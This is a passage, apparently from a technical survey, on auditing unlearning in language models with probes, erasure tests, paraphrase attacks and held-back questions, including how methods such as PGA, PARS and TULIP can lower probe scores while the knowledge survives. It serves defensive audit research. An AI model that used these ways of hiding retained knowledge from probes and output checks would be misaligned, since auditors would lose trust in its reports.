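A single prompt also defines the second reader too narrowly, because users choose their own prompts and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model. A risk assessment should use a family that includes the later layers under every change these people could make. This larger family can use dormant knowledge that the model as it stands cannot. In their hijacking experiment, Kim and colleagues used a different reader, the later layers of a model that had never learned the facts.

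*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which counts only what a reader gains from one variable beyond what another already provides. In an audit, the first variable could be the unlearned model's hidden state for a question, and the second could be the retain-only model's hidden state for the same question. The measure would then count only the information about the answer that a reader can get from the unlearned model but not from a model that never saw the forget set.

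### When the output scores already contain the answer

A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers without detecting anything that the later layers miss. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines models that judged validity by answering yes or no. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, said yes to everything and so scored 50%. Its score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no" by more on valid items than on invalid ones, but the gap was always above the threshold for answering "yes". Moving that threshold to a value fitted on other kinds of items raised accuracy to 81.0%. By 4 billion parameters, the direction the model uses to answer separated valid from invalid items as well as the best probe direction did.

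Unlearning could easily produce the same pattern, for example by making "I don't know" the most probable reply to every question about an author while leaving the order of the other replies intact. Before concluding that a probe has found hidden information, an auditor should therefore give the model's output scores the same advantages as the probe, by fitting a threshold or comparing only the candidate answers. If the scores then match the probe's accuracy, the information is reaching the output, and a small change may be enough to make the model state it.

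### Hidden knowledge in models that never unlearned anything

Ordinary models also hold facts that they don't state, so an auditor needs to know how large that gap usually is. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured it for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They define a model's knowledge of an answer, relative to some method of scoring candidates, as

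$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer outscores the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}} .$$

A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its hidden states gets a higher $K$ than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Its candidate answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking answers by the probability the model assigned to them put the right answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and ranking by the probability of "True", did so in five. A linear probe trained on other questions did so in all eight.

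Averaged across models and question types, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than the best output-based method's, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in those samples.

Given these figures, an auditor has to measure the gap between a model's probe and its outputs both before and after unlearning. If the original model's probe already beats its outputs by 40%, a similar gap after unlearning isn't a sign that the method removed knowledge from the outputs but left it in the representations.

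The probe can rank answers but can't propose them. Picking the answer it ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer whenever the model had failed to produce it, accuracy rose to 32.0%. A ranking may be enough for someone looking for a birthplace, because they can supply a list of cities. It would be much less useful for extracting a laboratory protocol that they don't already have.

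In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest that much hidden knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that needs the right context. They count a fact as encoded if a model usually reproduces it when given the original Wikipedia text that precedes it. They count it as known only if the model also answers four differently worded questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without extended reasoning. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models encoded but did not know directly.

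An unlearning audit can use both conditions by giving the model the forget-set passage up to the answer and by letting it reason before answering. Reasoning may also help the model infer an answer that it no longer stores. Calderon and colleagues therefore measure encoding without reasoning, and separately categorize facts that a model gets right only by reasoning and doesn't seem to encode. Testing a retain-only model with the same time to reason would show how much inference contributes.

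### Erasing what the probe reads

If later layers use a piece of information, deleting it from the hidden state should change the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, built a test on this idea:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as each word's part of speech.
2. Project the hidden states onto the space that the probe can't see, which removes every direction it used.
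3. Train a new probe on what remains and repeat, until no probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the stripped hidden states and measure how much worse it does.
5. Remove the same number of random directions and compare.

They tested BERT, a 2018 language model, on predicting words from its final hidden states. Its accuracy was 94% before any removal.

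| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

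The probes decoded phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random directions. Removing grammatical relations caused a huge drop, but this is much weaker evidence that BERT uses them than the size of the drop suggests. The removal took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive.

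Even the finding about phrase boundaries holds only for one layer and one condition. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. BERT could also see the word it had to predict in this experiment. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends reduced accuracy slightly more than random removal did, from 57.7% to 56.2% compared with 57.3%.

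### Why removing one direction is not enough

Researchers often shorten this test to a single removal. They delete the one direction that the probe found and take a small effect as proof that the model doesn't use the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a two-number example of what goes wrong. Let a hidden state hold the same fact $y$ twice,

$$h=(y,\,y),$$

and let the probe read the first number. Removing that direction leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe fails, but a refitted probe reads $y$ from the second number just as well. If the later layers use the first number, the model's accuracy collapses although the fact is still there. If they use the second, nothing happens although the model depends on the fact. Neither outcome reveals whether the model needs $y$.

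Jiang found this in trained networks. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, a refitted probe scored 1.000 both before and after the removal. The score went from 0.987 to 0.988 in Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, which was tracking whether a string contained an odd number of ones.

Repeating the removal reversed the conclusion about that odd-or-even task, called parity. Deleting one direction from small networks had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then removed 256 of the 768 directions from fine-tuned versions of two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. The models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their accuracy above chance, respectively, but less than 0.03 when random subspaces of the same size were removed. Chance is 50%, so a loss of 0.71 would take a perfect model down to 64.5%.

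These averages come from four training runs per model, and the runs vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The erasure was usually incomplete. Only four of 16 runs on pretrained models reached chance within the limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds. On the bracket task, removing random directions from Pythia caused losses of up to 0.418, so much less of the damage can be attributed to the probe's directions.

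A small Mamba network is the best example of a model that doesn't need the information a probe decodes from it. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe for parity scored 0.514, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the network solved the task as well as before. It may still have used a nonlinear trace of parity that no linear probe can read.

The number of labelled examples also limits erasure. Elazar and colleagues trained their probes on 100,000 tokens, while TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions. With so few examples, new probes may fall to chance accuracy because they can't find the remaining directions, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the fact was gone.

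### What the memorisation direction does

Rupa and Andy argue from a single removal experiment that the trace of memorisation their probe reads is separate from what makes a model recite. They deleted the probe's direction from Pythia-70M's residual stream at depth four. The gap over their paraphrase control fell from +0.643 to +0.161 at that depth, but the model kept reciting. Its log-probability on the seven memorised passages fell by 0.053 to 0.116 nats per token, so each token kept 89% to 95% of its earlier probability on average.

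The experiment supports the narrower claim that recitation doesn't depend much on this one direction at this depth. Some of the signature remained there after the removal, and later layers partly rebuilt it. In a related experiment with repeated removals, the probe's score fell below 0.55 only after four directions were removed. A convincing test would erase the signature at every depth until refitted probes fail, then compare the effect on recitation with that of random removals of the same size.

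Even the single direction may have contributed a little, since other text lost 0.025 nats of log-probability per token and the memorised passages lost two to five times as much.

The separation is also less surprising because the probe detects whether a passage is memorised, and its training rewards only what several passages have in common. To recite the MIT licence, a model has to predict that licence's next words, and a shared signal of familiarity doesn't supply them. A model could therefore lose either the signal or the text and keep the other. Rupa and Andy's score is evidence about a signal left by training, so an auditor who wants to know whether the passage itself survives also has to test whether the model can produce its wording.

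### Causal tests on a model that has stopped answering

Amnesic probing requires a behaviour that erasure can make worse. An unlearned model fails to name the birthplace, so erasing the birthplace from its hidden states may change nothing even if the knowledge is dormant. The auditor first has to find a condition in which the model gives the answer, such as a paraphrased question or a prompt that supplies the start of the answer. If erasing the probe's subspace then stops the model from giving the answer, and erasing random subspaces of the same size doesn't, the model was probably using information in that subspace.

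The probability of the right answer can also show that the model uses what the probe decodes, even if the right answer is never the model's top choice. Suppose the unlearned model gives "Lisbon" less probability for authors born in Lisbon than for authors born in Oslo, and does the reverse with "Oslo". The later layers can only lower the probability of the right city for each author if they have some information about which city is right. Erasing that information should make the right answer more probable.

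A probe's weights alone can't show which parts of the hidden state affect the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's output. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe used and 1% for random features.

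Another test is to disable the part of a model that suppresses an answer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models examples with consistently wrong labels, which the models tended to copy. On 14 classification tasks, GPT-J's accuracy was 37.4% with wrong labels and 65.5% with correct ones. Switching off the attention heads in its later layers raised accuracy with wrong labels to 47.6% and barely affected accuracy with correct ones. Its middle layers had therefore held better answers than the ones it gave.

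For unlearning, switching off a component has an advantage over patching in activations from the original model. It adds no forgotten facts, so an answer that returns must come from knowledge left in the unlearned model or from a guess. But the technique won't work everywhere. Switching off the late heads didn't help in GPT-NeoX, another language model in the same experiment.

### Answers that come back

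Paraphrasing is the simplest way to look for dormant knowledge. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested unlearned models that, on the phrasings used in training, appeared to match a model that had never learned the facts. On new paraphrases, the unlearned models gave the right answers log-probabilities that were on average 2.82 nats higher than a model without the facts would. Gradient ascent, NPO and a related method mostly suppressed the answers only for the phrasings included in their loss, and 77% to 87% of the models they produced failed the paraphrase test.

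Giving the model the first token of an answer is a stronger hint, and it needs its own control because it makes the rest easier to guess. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which studies failures of recall in ordinary models, compares the correct first token with the first tokens of equally probable wrong answers of the same type. If the model gives a forgotten author's genre after the correct token but completes the wrong ones just as readily, the cue explains the correct answer, which is therefore not evidence that the model still knows the genre.

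In one case, RMU left some of the knowledge dormant. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal analysis of an unlearned Zephyr-7B, divides the method's effect into two parts. The shallow part is the displacement of hidden states that RMU trains for, which makes the later layers produce gibberish on hazardous subjects. Counteracting this displacement restored coherent text and about 71% of the accuracy lost on WMDP's biology questions, but only 45% on its cybersecurity questions.

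The intervention did not reverse the rest of the loss, which the analysis attributes to a deeper effect. RMU may have caused this by changing what some neurons write into the residual stream, but preliminary experiments on this were inconclusive. The missing knowledge may also have survived in a form that the intervention couldn't reach, so the 71% is better read as a minimum for how much knowledge was dormant.

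Multiple-choice accuracy can overstate how much knowledge a model has recovered. In an informal 2026 check on two RMU-style versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 40% to 47% of the apparently recovered answers had supporting reasoning. The rest had contradictory explanations or text that didn't support the chosen letter. But answers that had been right all along had supporting reasoning 60% to 63% of the time, so a large part of the incoherence came from the unlearned models in general.

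### Is decodable information already a failure?

Goel and colleagues hold that successful unlearning should leave no extractable information about the forget set, and argue that laws such as the GDPR require this stronger kind of deletion. Patil and colleagues count a fact as incompletely deleted if an attacker can extract it within a fixed number of guesses. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the model's later layers use the fact, because anyone who downloads the weights can train a probe, perhaps on people they already know about, and use it to expose someone else's details.

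The standard of "no extractable information" is too strict if taken literally, because a model trained only on the retained data would also fail it whenever a fact can be inferred from that data. The standard makes sense for information beyond what that model holds. The harm also depends on what the probe extracts. Extracting a home address is harmful in itself, but a signal that distinguishes memorised text from other text may reveal only that the model once trained on the memorised text. That matters a great deal if the text is a medical record, but very little if it is a software licence.

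The opposing view is that only information the model can use matters for risk. Barez and colleagues note that later layers may never use a property that a probe decodes. Someone who can only send prompts to a model can't attach a probe to it, so information about a pathogen that later layers don't use doesn't help them. An audit that treated all decodable traces as dangerous could also push developers towards methods that damage the model to remove harmless traces.

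Evidence is mixed on whether decodable traces predict later recovery. Goel and colleagues found moderate correlations between residual information and recovery. In *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), a measure of how accessible forgotten knowledge is inside a model also predicted how much of it returned after retraining, with a correlation of 0.33 after controlling for how much the model had visibly forgotten and how useful it remained. But the measure couldn't predict which facts would return, so it would be little help to someone asking about their own record.

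In Yong and colleagues' image classifiers, a linear probe recognised 74.7% of the forgotten class after unlearning with Amnesiac, compared with 45.1% in the retrained network. Yet the Amnesiac networks were the ones that never regained the class in the relearning test. The probe could decode information that the networks themselves couldn't easily use.

The disagreement is largely about who will have access to the model. If a developer releases the weights, or has promised a person that their data is gone, decodable information beyond the retain-only level is already a failure. If the weights stay private and the aim is to keep users from obtaining dangerous instructions, the auditor can reasonably rely more on how the model responds to hostile prompts. The auditor must reassess that choice if the operator later offers fine-tuning, because customers could then change the layers that were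 not using the information.

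## Auditing a model that was trained against a probe

A probe's score is independent evidence about a model only if nothing in training rewarded a low score. When a developer includes the probe in the unlearning loss, training can lower the score either by removing the knowledge or by moving it to a part of the hidden state that this probe doesn't read.

This is a case of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Output tests for unlearning already have this problem. *Position* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which "better unlearning" often means suppressing answers to the benchmark's own prompts more reliably.

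A developer can make a probe unreliable in the same way without including it in the training loss. Training twenty unlearned models and releasing the one with the lowest probe score also selects for knowledge that the probe can't detect.

### Frozen, refitted and closed-form readers

How much a low score is still worth depends on what the developer trained against.

| Method | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
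|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe in the loss | That one probe still works | Any new probe, even of the same kind at the same layer |
| Probe refitted during training | The probe still works as well as it could be fitted along the way | A new probe fitted after training; other kinds of reader, layers and positions |
| Closed-form erasure | A linear reader beats a constant guess, on the data used for the erasure | Nonlinear readers, new data, subgroups |

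A frozen probe is the easiest to defeat. If a hidden state stores a fact twice, as in the two-number example $(y,y)$, and the probe reads only the first number, training can satisfy the loss by setting that number to zero. A new probe can then recover the fact from the second number.

Refitting the probe during training only partly closes this loophole. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets. They also trained a small second network, the adversary, to predict the author's race from the first network's hidden state, while training the first network to make the adversary fail. The adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0% accuracy,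 and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

A classifier had reached 64.5% accuracy without an adversary, so the training removed a little over half of the advantage over guessing on the original data. It had much less effect on another pair of tasks, where a new classifier predicted the author's age with 57.3% accuracy after adversarial training and 59.4% without it. Larger adversaries, a heavier penalty and several adversaries at once each helped somewhat, but none removed all the information.

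The adversarial probe is trained on hidden states that change with every update to the model. A probe trained afterward has an easier task because the hidden states are fixed and it can train to convergence. An auditor therefore can't use the adversarial probe's final score to measure how much of the unlearned knowledge remains.

### A guarantee against linear readers

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses no adversary. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that if every class has the same average hidden state, and only then, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises.

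One direction of the proof shows that a linear probe gains nothing from the hidden state if every class has the same average hidden state. With a convex loss, the probe's average loss on a class is at least as large as the loss from always giving its average prediction for that class. Because the probe is linear, that average prediction depends only on the class's average hidden state. If all classes have the same average, the probe's average prediction is also the same for all of them, and a constant prediction does at least as well as the probe.

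To make the averages equal, LEACE changes each hidden state $h$ to

$$r(h)=h-M^{+}P\,M\,(h-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state, and $M$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions. The projection $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and $M^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the correlation while keeping the average squared change to the states as small as possible. For a yes-or-no property, this removes a single direction.

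LEACE is also a good tool for amnesic probing because it removes so few dimensions. It removed 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT. Repeated projection removed 360, yet a probe was still more accurate than always guessing the most common tag.

The guarantee covers only linear probes evaluated with a convex loss. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 3 or −3 for true statements and 1 or −1 for false ones, all equally often. The average is zero for both groups, so a fully trained logistic regression gives every statement a probability of 0.5. A probe that squares the number can still label every statement correctly. Even the linear rule "true if the number exceeds 2" is right 75% of the time, which the guarantee allows because accuracy is not a convex loss.

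In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what LEACE leaves behind in image embeddings, the vectors that a vision model computes from pictures. They point out that a fully fitted linear probe must score an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for the erasure. That score therefore does not measure leakage on new data, where the class averages are only approximately equal.

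He and colleagues also found information that an average over all the data hides. They erased signs of a chest tube from embeddings of chest X-rays, in a dataset where tubes were strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a reader could still detect the tube. The same thing could happen with forgotten authors, as in this invented set of ten:

| | Born in Lisbon | Born in Oslo |
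|---|---|---|
| Novelists | 4 authors, each at 2 | 1 author at 8 |
| Poets | 1 author at −8 | 4 authors, each at −2 |

Both cities average zero, so the condition holds. But a threshold at 5 separates the cities among novelists, and a threshold at −5 separates them among poets.

LEACE does not change the weights that computed the concept, and a later layer can turn nonlinear traces back into linear ones. The *LEACE* paper therefore fits a separate eraser for each layer, working from first to last because each edit changes the states that the next layer produces. The paper leaves open whether a model trained under a linear-erasure constraint would learn to store the concept in a completely nonlinear form.

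### Probe-geometry alignment

Rupa and Andy argue that LEACE doesn't suit memorised text, because it assumes a fixed concept and the direction that marks memorisation moves as the model trains. Their own method, probe-geometry alignment, or PGA, refits the direction along the way. It minimises

$$\lambda_c L_{\text{clean}}+\frac{\lambda}{N|\mathcal A|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal A}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(\hat w_d\cdot\bigl[h_d(m_i)-h_d(c_i)\bigr]\Bigr)^2 .$$

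$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on other text, $m_i$ is a memorised passage, and $c_i$ is its paraphrase. $\mathcal A$ is the set of depths that training covers, $h_d$ is the hidden state at the last token, and $\hat w_d$ is the direction a probe uses at depth $d$ to tell memorised passages from paraphrases. On Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy refit $\hat w_d$ every 25 steps. The penalty acts on one number per depth and does not constrain the rest of the hidden state.

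The table compares PGA with the other methods tested on the same model. Recall suppression is the drop in log-probability per token on the memorised passages. Capability retained is the original model's perplexity on other text divided by the new model's.

| Method | Recall suppression (nats) | Capability retained | Probe accuracy at last depth, sign corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 100% | 0.929 |
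| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 1.9% | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 38.9% | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 67.0% | 0.857 |
| Refusal tuning | 1.05 | 79.4% | 0.929 |
| PGA | 3.25 | 88.6% | 1.000 |

PGA suppressed recall more than refusal tuning did and kept more of the model's ability. A drop of 3.25 nats makes each token of a memorised passage about 26 times less likely on average. Penalising the whole difference between the hidden states, instead of one direction, reduced ability far more for each nat of suppression.

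The probe column needs more care. The 1.000 in the last row comes from a new probe whose raw accuracy was 0.000. It put every held-out text in the wrong class. An auditor who expected erasure to lower the score might take that zero as complete success. But a probe with nothing to go on would be right about half the time, and reversing all of this probe's answers gives every correct label. Rupa and Andy therefore report

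$$\max(\text{acc},\,1-\text{acc}).$$

Applying the correction changes the verdict only for models trained against the probe. In an audit of ten versions of a small test model, the highest score over all depths was the same with and without the correction for seven of them. The other three were PGA models, and the correction raised their highest scores from 0.650 to between 0.778 and 0.811.

### Why a new probe can be wrong every time

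Rupa and Andy conclude that the classes remain fully separable for anyone who fixes the sign. However, the zero in their leave-one-out test may have another cause. PGA pushes the differences between memorised passages and paraphrases towards an average of zero. If they average zero, leaving out one pair makes the average of the remaining differences point in the opposite direction to that pair's difference.

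An example with three pairs and a single number shows the effect:

| Pair | Memorised | Paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

A probe trained on pairs 2 and 3 learns that memorised passages have the lower number, so it gets pair 1 wrong. A probe trained on pairs 1 and 2 learns the reverse and gets pair 3 wrong, and one trained on pairs 1 and 3 gets pair 2 wrong. The raw accuracy is therefore 0 and the corrected accuracy is 1, even though no single threshold on this number classifies more than four of the six texts correctly.

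An attacker who knows the other passages in the training objective could still use the reversal to identify the missing one. But a score of 1.000 after correction wouldn't show that one flipped direction distinguishes memorised text in general. An auditor could test that by fitting one probe to all the passages PGA trained on, setting its sign using memorised passages that PGA never used, and scoring it on others of that kind.

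### How much the comparison can bear

The correction also raises the score expected by chance. With seven passages, random guessing averages 0.500 before correction and 0.656 after it. Shuffling the labels gives a 5% threshold of 0.929 for the best of five depths, which equals the original model's score at the last depth.

The table therefore can't rank the methods by what they leave in the hidden states. Scores of 1.000 and 0.929 differ by only one text. Another version of the probe test gave the same PGA model 0.857, and no two rows in the table differ by more than the gap between that score and 1.000. The methods can be compared on recall and capability, but the probe scores support only the weaker conclusion that no method clearly removed the signal.

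Probing different token positions is more informative. PGA trained against readings at the last token, so Rupa and Andy fitted new linear probes to the average over all token positions. At depths three to five, the probes scored 0.914, 0.940 and 0.955. A probe that was guessing would score that high less than 2% of the time at any one depth, because nearly all seven passages would have to fall on the same side. The signal had very probably survived in the average.

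They then extended the training to averaged positions. At depth three, a new linear probe's score on the average fell to 0.548, below the corrected score expected from guessing, and recall suppression rose to 4.84 nats. The best nonlinear classifier still scored 0.789 there, but this overstates the evidence for a leak because it is the highest score from eight kinds of classifier. With seven passages, even a single probe that guesses reaches 0.857 one time in eight. At the last depth, the best score returned to 0.929.

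The result also depends on which layer is probed. Rupa and Andy trained Mistral-7B against probes at five depths, and corrected accuracy at those depths fell from at least 0.988 to between 0.500 and 0.714. With only five passages, guessing averages about 0.69. A probe at a depth outside the training objective still scored 0.881.

### PARS

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained against the generative probes that they had used to recover forgotten answers. Their method, PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), solves

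$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\Bigl[L_f(\theta)+\alpha L_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}D_\ell(\theta,\phi_\ell)\Bigr].$$

$L_f$ is the NPO loss on the forget set and $L_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set. $D_\ell$ is the average loss of a decoder $\phi_\ell$ that predicts forget-set text from the hidden states at layer $\ell$. The decoders learn to make $D_\ell$ small, and the model learns to make it large. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance among the three losses.

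In theory, this loss has an upper limit. A decoder could always set its weights to zero and give every token the same probability. With Llama-2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, its loss would then be $\log 32{,}000$, or 10.4 nats per token, so the best decoder never does worse. If the training log shows a higher loss, the decoders' failure shows only that they had not adapted to the changes in the model, much like the adversary's 49.0% in the tweet experiment.

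The percentages in the paper's text don't follow from its tables. In this comparison, "PARS" is the score after unlearning with PARS, and SAM is the NPO variant meant to resist relearning.

| Measure | Scores | Reduction from the tables | Reduction in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, answer found in 64 samples | Original 84.3, PARS 73.7 | 12.6% | 82.7% |
| MUSE-News, VerbMem after relearning | SAM 41.3, PARS 26.8 | 35.1% | 61% |
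| MUSE-News, KnowMem after relearning | SAM 50.1, PARS 45.3 | 9.6% | 19% |

The text also reports perfect forgetting on TOFU, but the table lists 13.0% correct answers, compared with 26.7% for the original model and 15.6% for SimNPO.

The relearning results are the most useful to an auditor because PARS did not train against relearning. On MUSE-News, PARS did clearly better than the other methods on verbatim text, where the best of them scored 39.5, and slightly better on facts. On TOFU, PARS and plain NPO both ended at 20.4 after relearning, but PARS started lower, so it regained 7.4 points while NPO regained 1.8.

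By contrast, Reisizadeh and colleagues' example of success tests the model with a decoder it was trained against. Decoders at layer 28 output 2005, the right year for the stag party, for the models unlearned with NPO, SAM and SimNPO, but "2 Silicon Valley techies" for the PARS model. On MUSE-News, PARS trained against decoders at layers 24, 26, 28 and 30, so the example shows that the optimisation worked at one of those layers. A decoder at layer 20 would be a better test because PARS did not train against that layer.

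### A membership score of −104.6

The strangest PARS result comes from Min-K%++, a membership test. For each token, the test takes the model's log-probability, subtracts the mean log-probability over the vocabulary and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages the lowest 40% of these values. Memorised text should score high, so Reisizadeh and colleagues treat a lower score on the forget set as better.

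The original model scores −1.8 on TOFU, the other unlearned models score between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scores −104.6. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the mean and standard deviation are weighted by the model's own probabilities. If the right token has a probability $q$ below one half, its value is $-\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. In this example, a value of −100 means the model gives the right token a probability of about one in 10,000 and is almost certain of the wrong one.

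A competent model that had never read a text wouldn't be this confident in the wrong words. Reisizadeh and colleagues give no score for a retain-only model, but it would presumably be much closer to −1.8 than to −104.6. If the average reflects most of the forget set and not a few extreme texts, anyone who can compute the score could identify the forgotten material by looking for very low values. PARS would then have reversed the membership signal, just as PGA reversed a probe. If someone had asked a company to delete their record, a very low score on that record would expose them as surely as the model reciting it.

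An audit should therefore test for membership in both directions and use the retain-only model's score as the target.

### TULIP and the logit lens

Kim and colleagues use the logit lens in training. For each token $t$ of a forget-set answer, their method, TULIP, finds the earliest layer from which the lens keeps ranking that token first. With $h$ as the hidden state at that layer and $w_t$ as the token's row in the unembedding, TULIP minimises

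$$\left(\frac{\mathrm{Norm}(h)\cdot w_t}{\lVert\mathrm{Norm}(h)\rVert\,\lVert w_t\rVert}\right)^2 .$$

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A second term keeps hidden states on retain-set text close to their original values at every layer. Because the loss squares the cosine, it penalizes an answer score far below zero as much as one equally far above. TULIP therefore avoids one cause of the kind of overshoot seen with PARS.

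At the chosen layer, the lens scores the answer by the dot product $\mathrm{Norm}(h)\cdot w_t$. A low score there shows that training reached its target, but it is weak evidence that the fact is gone. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, and the unembedding reads "Lisbon" from the first and "Oslo" from the second. An author born in Lisbon starts at $(3,0,4)$, where the squared cosine is 0.36. After training, authors born in Lisbon are at $(0,0,5)$ and those born in Oslo are at $(0,0,-5)$. The loss and the lens scores for both cities are zero, but a linear probe can read every birthplace from the third number.

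Other audits also become somewhat less informative. Recall measured with the lens at neighbouring layers will fall along with the trained reading. Generative probes initialised as copies of the unembedding start with the direction that training cleared, so they need enough data to find another. Transplants close to the last layer depend on much the same direction. Probes initialised differently are more likely to find the third number, as are transplants from earlier layers into the original model, whose later layers may still be able to use it.

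Kim and colleagues report tests outside the training objective. On the WMDP biology questions, which other people wrote independently of the training documents, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 37.0%, so about 30% of the original model's advantage over guessing remained. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell from 42.7% to 26.7%, so about 10% of the advantage remained.

On TOFU, Kim and colleagues measured forget quality, the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model's preference for true answers with the retain-only model's. With ten authors forgotten, forget quality was 0.89 on the original questions and 0.81 on paraphrases. Compressing the weights to 4 bits lowered it to 0.30. They suspect that a change along a single direction is too fine to survive such rounding. A p-value of 0.30 still indicates no clear difference between the two models, so this result neither shows that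 the facts came back nor rules it out.

### Questions that training never used

The same problem appears without a classifier. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, which uses "probe" to mean a question put to the model, trained small open models on invented facts, applied various unlearning methods, and compared the results with a reference model trained on the same data minus the forget set. One common criterion is how closely a model's output probabilities match the reference's on the wordings used in training. The paper's paraphrase test showed that models can meet this criterion and still retain the facts.

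Choosing between models by this criterion gave worse results. Across 15 combinations of model and random seed, the preferred candidate was on average 5.17 nats away from the reference on reworded forgotten facts. Two retrained models typically differ by less than one nat on such a fact, so ordinary variation between training runs can't explain the gap.

The study kept one set of question templates sealed and used it once, on models whose true condition was known. Its screen rejected the models that still had all the facts in 45 of 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44. But a crude trick, subtracting 10 from the score of each forgotten answer's tokens, let a model with its knowledge intact pass all the output tests in 12 of 45 cases. The subtraction happens after the last hidden state, so a probe or a transplant would find the original model's hidden states unchanged. This is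 a good reason to hold back internal tests as well as questions.

A held-back test also needs enough items to be able to fail a model. The study first compared four forgotten facts with four facts that the model had never learned, a comparison whose smallest possible p-value is 1 in 70. With 20 candidate models to judge, the correction for multiple tests required a p-value of 1 in 400 or lower, so no model could fail, however much forgotten knowledge it retained. Raising the number of never-learned facts to 16 lowered the smallest possible p-value to 1 in 4,845, and rejections rose from none to 498 of the 820 candidates. Adding such facts takes little work because they play no part in unlearning.

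### Running the audit

1. **Find out what training used.** The developer should list every probe, lens, layer, token position and set of questions that entered the loss or helped to choose between models. Their scores show whether training reached its target.
2. **Hold back instruments.** At least one internal test and one set of questions should stay with the auditor until the weights are final. If the developer sees the results and trains again, those instruments are spent and the next audit needs others.
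3. **Refit after training.** The auditor freezes the final model and trains new probes to the end, on different authors or passages from those in the test. The probes saved from unlearning are useful only as a check that the code works.
4. **Change the reader, the layer and the position.** If training used a linear probe at the last token of layer 20, the audit should include nonlinear readers, averages over positions, and layers well away from 20. After LEACE, it should also look within subgroups.
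5. **Correct the sign, and correct the null in the same way.** Each shuffle of the labels should repeat the whole search over readers, layers and positions, then record the best corrected score. With only a handful of passages, this null will be so high that more passages help more than more probes.
6. **Probe something the model should still know.** If the new probes also fail on retained authors, training may have made the hidden states hard to read in general. Failure on the forgotten authors is then weak evidence that their facts are gone.
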